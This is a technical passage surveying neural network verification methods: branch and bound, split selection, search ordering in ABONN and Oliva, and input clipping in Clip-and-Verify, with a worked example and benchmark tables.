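None of these neural network studies uses the strategies that Ma and colleagues proposed in 2011, so the case for applying them to networks is based on how the strategies work rather than on direct measurements.

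Shortest-distance search cannot guide the choice between active and inactive neurons in a feed-forward network. In an ordinary program, distance is useful because one side of a branch may lead toward the target and the other away from it. But every path through a feed-forward network reaches the output, and both sides of a ReLU branch are the same distance from it. The search would therefore continue whichever path it had already followed furthest.

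Guidance has to come from numbers instead. Baldoni and colleagues describe a related strategy for programs, which measures how close a run comes to satisfying a target branch's condition. If the condition is a = c, the measure is |a − c|, and the search prefers paths with smaller values. A path that has not reached the branch gets the worst possible score.

This measure suits networks because every run reaches the final check and gets a useful score. In the running example, the input (0.5, 0.2) gives y = 1, which is 1.5 short of the bad set, while (1, 1) gives y = 2, which is 0.5 short. A search for counterexamples would therefore concentrate on inputs near (1, 1). Verifiers that use gradient search to look for counterexamples already follow this principle.

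A small margin can also mislead the search, as it does here, since no input in the square reaches 2.5. Margins from individual runs cannot prove that 2.5 is unreachable, because a proof needs bounds that hold for all the inputs on a path.

Call-chain-backward search transfers better to neural networks. A layer passes its values to the next layer, much as a function passes arguments to the function it calls. A search could start at the last hidden layer, find the activation patterns that can lead to a bad output, and move back one layer at a time. Each layer in a simple feed-forward network follows exactly one other layer, whereas a function can have many callers, so the search would never have to choose between calls, which is where shortest-distance search went wrong on mknod.

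It would still face the problem from the third test program, because it would lack the constraints that earlier layers place on their outputs. Suppose the search starts at the ReLUs of the running example, with z1 and z2 unknown. Three of the four activation patterns can then give y ≥ 2.5. For example, z1 = 3 and z2 = −1 give y = 3 with only a1 active. The forward bounds z1 ≤ 2 and z2 ≤ 2 exclude two of these three patterns. These bounds play the same role as the constraint m ≥ 30 in the test program.

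Mixing forward and backward search therefore has much the same advantage in networks. Vegas and DeepSRGR already do this in their forward-backward loop, but they store bounds on each neuron instead of collecting individual paths, as call-chain-backward search does. A layer of 100 unstable neurons could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ paths. The bounds cover all of them together but may also include values that no path can produce.

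The two problems also differ in what counts as success. Ma and colleagues look for one path to the target, so searching in a good order can avoid almost all of the work. When an output property is true, no path violates it, and the verifier has to rule out every one. Checking a fixed list of paths in a different order then saves nothing. To save work, the verifier has to remove paths from the list or rule out many of them at once.

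Experiments by Böing and colleagues show that pruning impossible paths does the first of these. Schlüter and Nolte point to forward abstraction for the second: if its bounds show that no path in part of the tree can produce a bad output, a tool can skip that part. This also removes paths that are possible but harmless, which a feasibility check would keep. If the region for the running example were the half of the square with x1 ≤ 0, the bound y ≤ x1 + 2 would settle the property immediately, although inputs in that half still follow three different paths.

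## Where does goal-directed search cut the cost of branch and bound?

To prove an output property, a verifier has to rule out a bad output under every activation pattern that the input region allows. Branch and bound covers many patterns with a single bound and divides them into smaller groups only if that bound is too loose. It keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem, and repeats these steps:

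1. Take a subproblem from the list and bound the output over it, usually by forward abstraction.
2. If the bound excludes the bad set, close the subproblem.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the input where the bound is worst. If the real output is bad, report a counterexample and stop.
4. If it is not, split the subproblem in two and add both parts to the list.

The property holds once the list of unresolved subproblems is empty. A search that splits on neurons can always finish, because U unstable neurons allow at most 2ᵁ cases and the network is linear in each. Zhou and colleagues point out that this limit halves each time a tighter bound stabilises a neuron, so stabilising ten neurons reduces the worst case by a factor of 1,024.

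In the running example, the first bound is y ≤ x1 + 2, which allows y = 3. Suppose the verifier splits on a2. If a2 is inactive, y equals a1, which is at most 2, so that case is verified. If a2 is active, the bound becomes y ≤ z1/2 + 1 + z2, which still reaches 3 at x1 = 1, x2 = −1. Splitting this case on a1 gives y = 2·x1 when a1 is active and y = z2 when it is inactive, and neither can exceed 2. The proof therefore takes five bound calculations, including the first.

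A verifier can use the output property to choose splits, order the open subproblems, and discard inputs that cannot produce a bad output.

### Choosing what to split

A good split can close part of the problem immediately. If the verifier splits the square at x1 = 0, the left half gets the bound y ≤ 4/3 and closes, while the right half gets y ≤ 8/3 and stays open. If it splits at x2 = 0 instead, both halves get y ≤ 8/3 and stay open. The verifier can guess the better choice before splitting from the bound y ≤ x1 + 2, which depends on x1 but not on x2.

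Neurify, from Wang, Pei and colleagues' *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), applies a similar idea to neurons. Its "directed constraint refinement" ranks the unstable neurons by the gradient of the output with respect to each one and splits the neuron with the largest gradient. It then checks the active and inactive cases separately, adding each case's condition to a linear program.

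Suppose the output in the running example were a1 + 0.1·a2. The upper line of each triangle is up to 1 above the ReLU, so relaxing a1 could add as much as 1 to the bound, while relaxing a2 could add only 0.1. The output's gradient is 1 with respect to a1 and 0.1 with respect to a2, so Neurify would split a1 first.

But the gradient does not show how loose each relaxation is. A neuron whose input lies in [−0.01, 2] has an upper line at most 0.01 above the ReLU, so splitting it gains little even if its gradient is large. Later rules such as BaBSR therefore also use the size of this gap.

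Neurify's ranking depends on which output the property concerns, but not on the threshold. Changing the bad set from y ≥ 2.5 to y ≥ 3 would leave the gradients unchanged. Neurify directs its search at the output without assuming that the output is bad.

### Choosing which subproblem to visit next

Plain branch and bound often visits subproblems in the order it created them. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ABONN, which first visits the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025), by a partly overlapping team, developed the idea further in Oliva. Both tools keep their baseline's bounding method and splitting rule and change only the order of visits.

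They give each open subproblem the score

λ·(depth/K) + (1 − λ)·(p/p_min).

Depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLU neurons in the network, and p is the verifier's lower bound on the margin by which the output satisfies the property. In an open subproblem p is negative, and dividing it by p_min, presumably the lowest such bound, scales it to between 0 and 1. A more negative p suggests that the subproblem is closer to a real violation. At greater depth, fewer neurons need a relaxation, so a negative p is less likely to be a false alarm.

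Both tools weight the two terms equally by default (λ = 0.5). In a network with 6,244 neurons, however, 20 splits add less than 0.002 to the score, so p largely determines the order.

Fukuda and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that violates its property. After the first split, the two subproblems have p = −2.52 and p = −2.65. ABONN continues with the second and finds a counterexample after five calls to the verifier, whereas breadth-first search needs seven.

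A search that always follows the highest score can get stuck in an unproductive branch, much as shortest-distance search can get stuck in a program. ABONN reduces this risk with Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against less explored ones. To choose between two children of a subproblem, it adds c·√(2·ln N / n) to each child's score, where N is the number of subproblems explored in the parent's branch and n is the number explored in the child's. The less explored child therefore gets the larger bonus.

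Oliva has a greedy variant with no such bonus and a variant based on simulated annealing, which makes more random choices early in the search. If the scores of two children differ by Δ, the annealing variant picks one at random with probability exp(−Δ/T) instead of following the ranking. The temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 1% each round. For a difference of 0.1, this probability starts at about 90% and is practically zero after 500 rounds.

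### Why order helps mainly when the property is false

A search for a counterexample can stop as soon as it finds one. Suppose a counterexample lies ten splits below the original problem, and the verifier rules out no subproblems before the search reaches it. A search that always chooses the right branch needs 21 calls to the verifier, one for the original problem and two for each split. Breadth-first search may need up to 2,047 calls.

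A proof has to close every subproblem, so the neuron-splitting proof of y < 2.5 needs the same five bound calculations whatever order it handles the open cases in.

Zhang and colleagues report that, for false properties, Oliva was typically about 2.5 times as fast as breadth-first search on one image classifier and about 3 times as fast on another, with maximum speed-ups of about 4 and 5 times. For true properties, it took about as long as breadth-first search.

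Fukuda and colleagues found the same pattern on a digit classifier, but on one network for photographs, ABONN was also faster at proving true properties. They suggest the new order led to better choices of neurons to split. However, their published algorithm chooses each neuron using only the splits that led to the current subproblem, so the order should not affect that choice, and the gain on true properties remains unexplained.

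### How many more problems ABONN and Oliva solved

Both studies tested robustness on two digit classifiers and three classifiers of small photographs, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The table gives the number of problems each method solved, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

| Tool and images | Problems | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABONN, digits | 216 | 154 | 139 | 149 |
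| ABONN, photographs | 336 | 76 | 110 | 248 |
| Oliva, digits | 178 | 161 | 131 | 162 greedy, 152 annealing |
| Oliva, photographs | 512 | 115 | 176 | 377 greedy, 358 annealing |

The new search order was much better on photographs and made little difference on digits. On the larger digit network, Oliva's annealing variant solved 53 of 78 problems, compared with 65 for breadth-first search. Zhang and colleagues also tested NeuralSAT, which used a random search for counterexamples before starting its proof. It solved 343 of the 690 problems in the Oliva study, compared with 539 for Oliva's greedy variant.

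If search order mainly helps to find counterexamples, most of the additional problems solved must involve false properties. Zhang and colleagues' choice of problems may have made such properties common. They started with a pixel change of 8/255 and adjusted it only if the first verifier call settled the problem. Zhou and colleagues used a change of 2/255 in several robustness tests on the same set of photographs. Allowing larger changes makes it more likely that the network will misclassify at least one altered image.

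The speed-up also varies widely between problems. Compared with breadth-first search, Oliva's greedy variant had a median speed-up of 2.2 times and a mean of 7.3, with results ranging from 81 times as fast to taking about 50 times as long. The highest ratios occur where breadth-first search took about 1,000 seconds, which was the time limit, so some of the true ratios may be higher.

ABONN's maximum speed-ups are less clear. The abstract gives 15.2 times for digits and 24.7 times for photographs, but the results section describes ranges of about 1 to 5 times for digits and 20 to 80 times for photographs.

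Random choices can help when a fixed order fails. In a comparison on 34 false properties, repeated runs of Oliva's annealing variant found counterexamples to several difficult properties that ABONN missed. In one case, ABONN still found no counterexample when Zhang and colleagues let it run past the time limit. But repeated runs use more computation, so the comparison does not show that a single annealing run is better.

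The comparison with α,β-CROWN needs similar caution. Both studies describe a machine with an eight-core processor and 16 GB of memory and mention no GPU. α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from bounding many subproblems in parallel on a GPU, so it would probably have solved more problems with one.

### Why verifiers keep intermediate bounds fixed

Tighter bounds would reduce the number of splits in a proof, but recomputing the intermediate bounds for every subproblem is usually too slow. Thousands of hidden neurons each need their own back-substitution, while the final bound may need only one.

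β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method in α,β-CROWN, can in principle optimise the intermediate bounds as well as the final one. Zhou and colleagues say that the extra computation far outweighs the benefit.

In the running example, if z1 and z2 keep their original range of [−2, 2], the upper bound on y remains x1 + 2 throughout the square. Any part of the square that includes x1 = 1 still has a bound of 3, however small that part is. Input splits therefore cannot prove the property unless the verifier also updates the hidden neurons' ranges.

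### Discarding inputs that are already safe

Clip-and-Verify updates these ranges with little computation by turning the bound on y into a constraint on the inputs. In the running example, x1 + 2 ≥ 2.5 gives x1 ≥ 0.5, which removes three quarters of the square.

Relaxed clipping turns such a constraint into a smaller input box. Write the constraint as g·x + h ≤ 0, and let the box have centre x̂ and half-widths ε. To find the new limit on input i, Zhou and colleagues set every other input to the value that leaves input i the most room, which gives

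xᵢ = −[h + Σ(gⱼ·x̂ⱼ − |gⱼ|·εⱼ)] / gᵢ,

where the sum covers all inputs except i. This is an upper limit if gᵢ is positive and a lower limit if gᵢ is negative. The method keeps the old limit if it is tighter. With one constraint, the result is the smallest box that contains all the remaining inputs.

In the example, the constraint is −x1 + 0.5 ≤ 0, so g = (−1, 0) and h = 0.5. The formula gives x1 a new lower limit of −0.5/(−1) = 0.5, and x2 keeps its full range because its coefficient is zero. On the smaller box, z1 and z2 both lie in [−0.5, 2], the same ranges DeepSRGR found. These ranges again give y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, which proves the property without a split. The verifier bounds the output twice, compared with five times in the neuron-splitting proof.

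Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to a neuron's bound instead of first shrinking the box. Suppose the neuron's lower bound is the minimum of a·x + c over the box. With the constraint added, the exact minimum is the largest value, over all β ≥ 0, of

(a + βg)·x̂ − Σ|aⱼ + βgⱼ|·εⱼ + c + βh.

Setting β = 0 gives the bound without the constraint. As β increases, the slope of this expression changes only where some aⱼ + βgⱼ equals zero. If any input satisfies the constraint, the maximum therefore occurs at one of these points or at β = 0. The method sorts the points and finds where the slope stops being positive.

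For z1 = x1 + x2 in the example, a = (1, 1) and c = 0, so the expression becomes −|1 − β| − 1 + 0.5β. It rises from −2 at β = 0 to its maximum of −0.5 at β = 1, then falls to −1 at β = 2. The new lower bound is therefore −0.5. Relaxed clipping gives the same bound because the boundary x1 = 0.5 is parallel to a side of the square.

Relaxed and complete clipping can give different results when a constraint is slanted. Suppose the remaining inputs are the half of the square [-1, 1]² where x1 + x2 ≤ 0. The smallest box around this triangle is the whole square, so relaxed clipping has no effect. For a neuron that computes x1 + 2·x2, complete clipping lowers the upper bound from 3 to 1.

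Clip-and-Verify can also show that a subproblem contains no bad inputs. If g·x + h is positive everywhere in the box, no input satisfies the constraint, and the verifier can close the subproblem without bounding the output again.

When the verifier splits an input range, it passes the parent's constraint to both halves and clips each half separately. This usually removes more than clipping the parent before the split. Relaxed clipping takes so little time that Zhou and colleagues recommend always using it. If a network has many unstable neurons, they apply complete clipping only to some of them, using BaBSR scores to choose those most likely to improve the final bound.

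### Fewer subproblems do not always mean less time

Zhou and colleagues tested Clip-and-Verify on three competition benchmarks that use input splits. The lsnc benchmark concerns the stability of neural controllers, acasxu uses the collision-avoidance networks described earlier, and nn4sys contains networks for use in computer systems. The relaxed clipping in the table runs after each split.

| Benchmark | Method | Subproblems | Total time |
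|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | No clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s |
| lsnc | Relaxed clipping | 66.4 million | 98 s |
| lsnc | Complete clipping | 5.3 million | 84 s |
| acasxu | No clipping | 7.2 million | 281 s |
| acasxu | Relaxed clipping | 2.6 million | 150 s |
| acasxu | Complete clipping | 1.5 million | 169 s |
| nn4sys | No clipping | 4.4 million | 1,581 s |
| nn4sys | Relaxed clipping | 2.3 million | 1,166 s |
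| nn4sys | Complete clipping | 2.1 million | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96.3% on lsnc, 78.6% on acasxu and 51.8% on nn4sys, but increased the average time per subproblem by factors of about 20, 2.8 and 3.7, respectively. On lsnc, a 27-fold reduction in subproblems therefore made verification only 1.4 times as fast. On nn4sys, the extra time per subproblem outweighed the reduction, and total time rose by 80%.

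Relaxed clipping reduced the total time on all three benchmarks and was the fastest method on acasxu and nn4sys. Both methods verified one more property on acasxu, 139 instead of 138, and the number verified on the other two benchmarks did not change.

The time savings over the version without clipping may be less reliable than the reductions in subproblems. Zhou and colleagues mark that version with the symbol they use elsewhere for results from the 2024 competition report, so its times may have been measured on different hardware. A hardware difference would not affect the comparison between relaxed and complete clipping.

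### Proofs that took more than a day

The gains mattered more on control problems that α,β-CROWN could not otherwise solve within three days. These problems use a Lyapunov function, which assigns an energy-like value to each state of a system. If this value always decreases, the system settles at its target. The verifier has to prove that the value decreases throughout a large region of states and that the system never leaves that region.

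| Task | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional quadrotor | Not finished | 58 hours | 22 hours |
| Same system, larger region | Not finished | Not finished | 29 hours |

On the first task, complete clipping needed 1.1 billion subproblems and relaxed clipping needed 2.6 billion. The average time per subproblem was also slightly lower with complete clipping, so the smaller number of subproblems made the proof faster. Zhou and colleagues develop α,β-CROWN themselves and did not include other verifiers in this experiment. It shows that clipping made α,β-CROWN capable of these proofs, but not how other tools would perform.

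### Clipping with split constraints

Image networks have too many inputs for input splits to work well, so Clip-and-Verify uses neuron splits. If one case assumes that a neuron's input is at least zero, the linear upper bound on that neuron must also be at least zero. This constrains the network's inputs, and constraints accumulate as the search makes more splits.

These constraints come from the verifier's splits, not from the bad set. The gains on image networks are therefore evidence that clipping helps, but not that working backward from the output saves time. The output property still affects the search through the BaBSR scores, which help choose the neurons to tighten.

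Zhou and colleagues added clipping to β-CROWN and to BICCOS, a related method that learns extra constraints during branch and bound. They ran both methods with and without clipping on the same hardware. The last column gives the most properties that any method could verify.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
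| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Clipping increased the number of verified properties by 17 for β-CROWN and by 19 for BICCOS, out of at most 426. On a vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, it raised the share of verified properties from 59% to 61%. The average time per verified property fell from 22.0 to 10.8 seconds, with almost 45% fewer subproblems.

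### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

α,β-CROWN's first places in VNN-COMP 2025 and 2026 do not show how much clipping contributed, because the rankings compare whole tools. Neither ABONN nor Oliva was among the top five tools in 2025 or the top six in 2026.

The 2026 results help explain why faster proofs may matter more than a better visiting order for finding counterexamples. SuperSimple, the baseline without branch and bound, found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Gradient search therefore already finds most of the counterexamples, so a new visiting order can add relatively few. Clipping can also help with proofs, where the gap is much larger.
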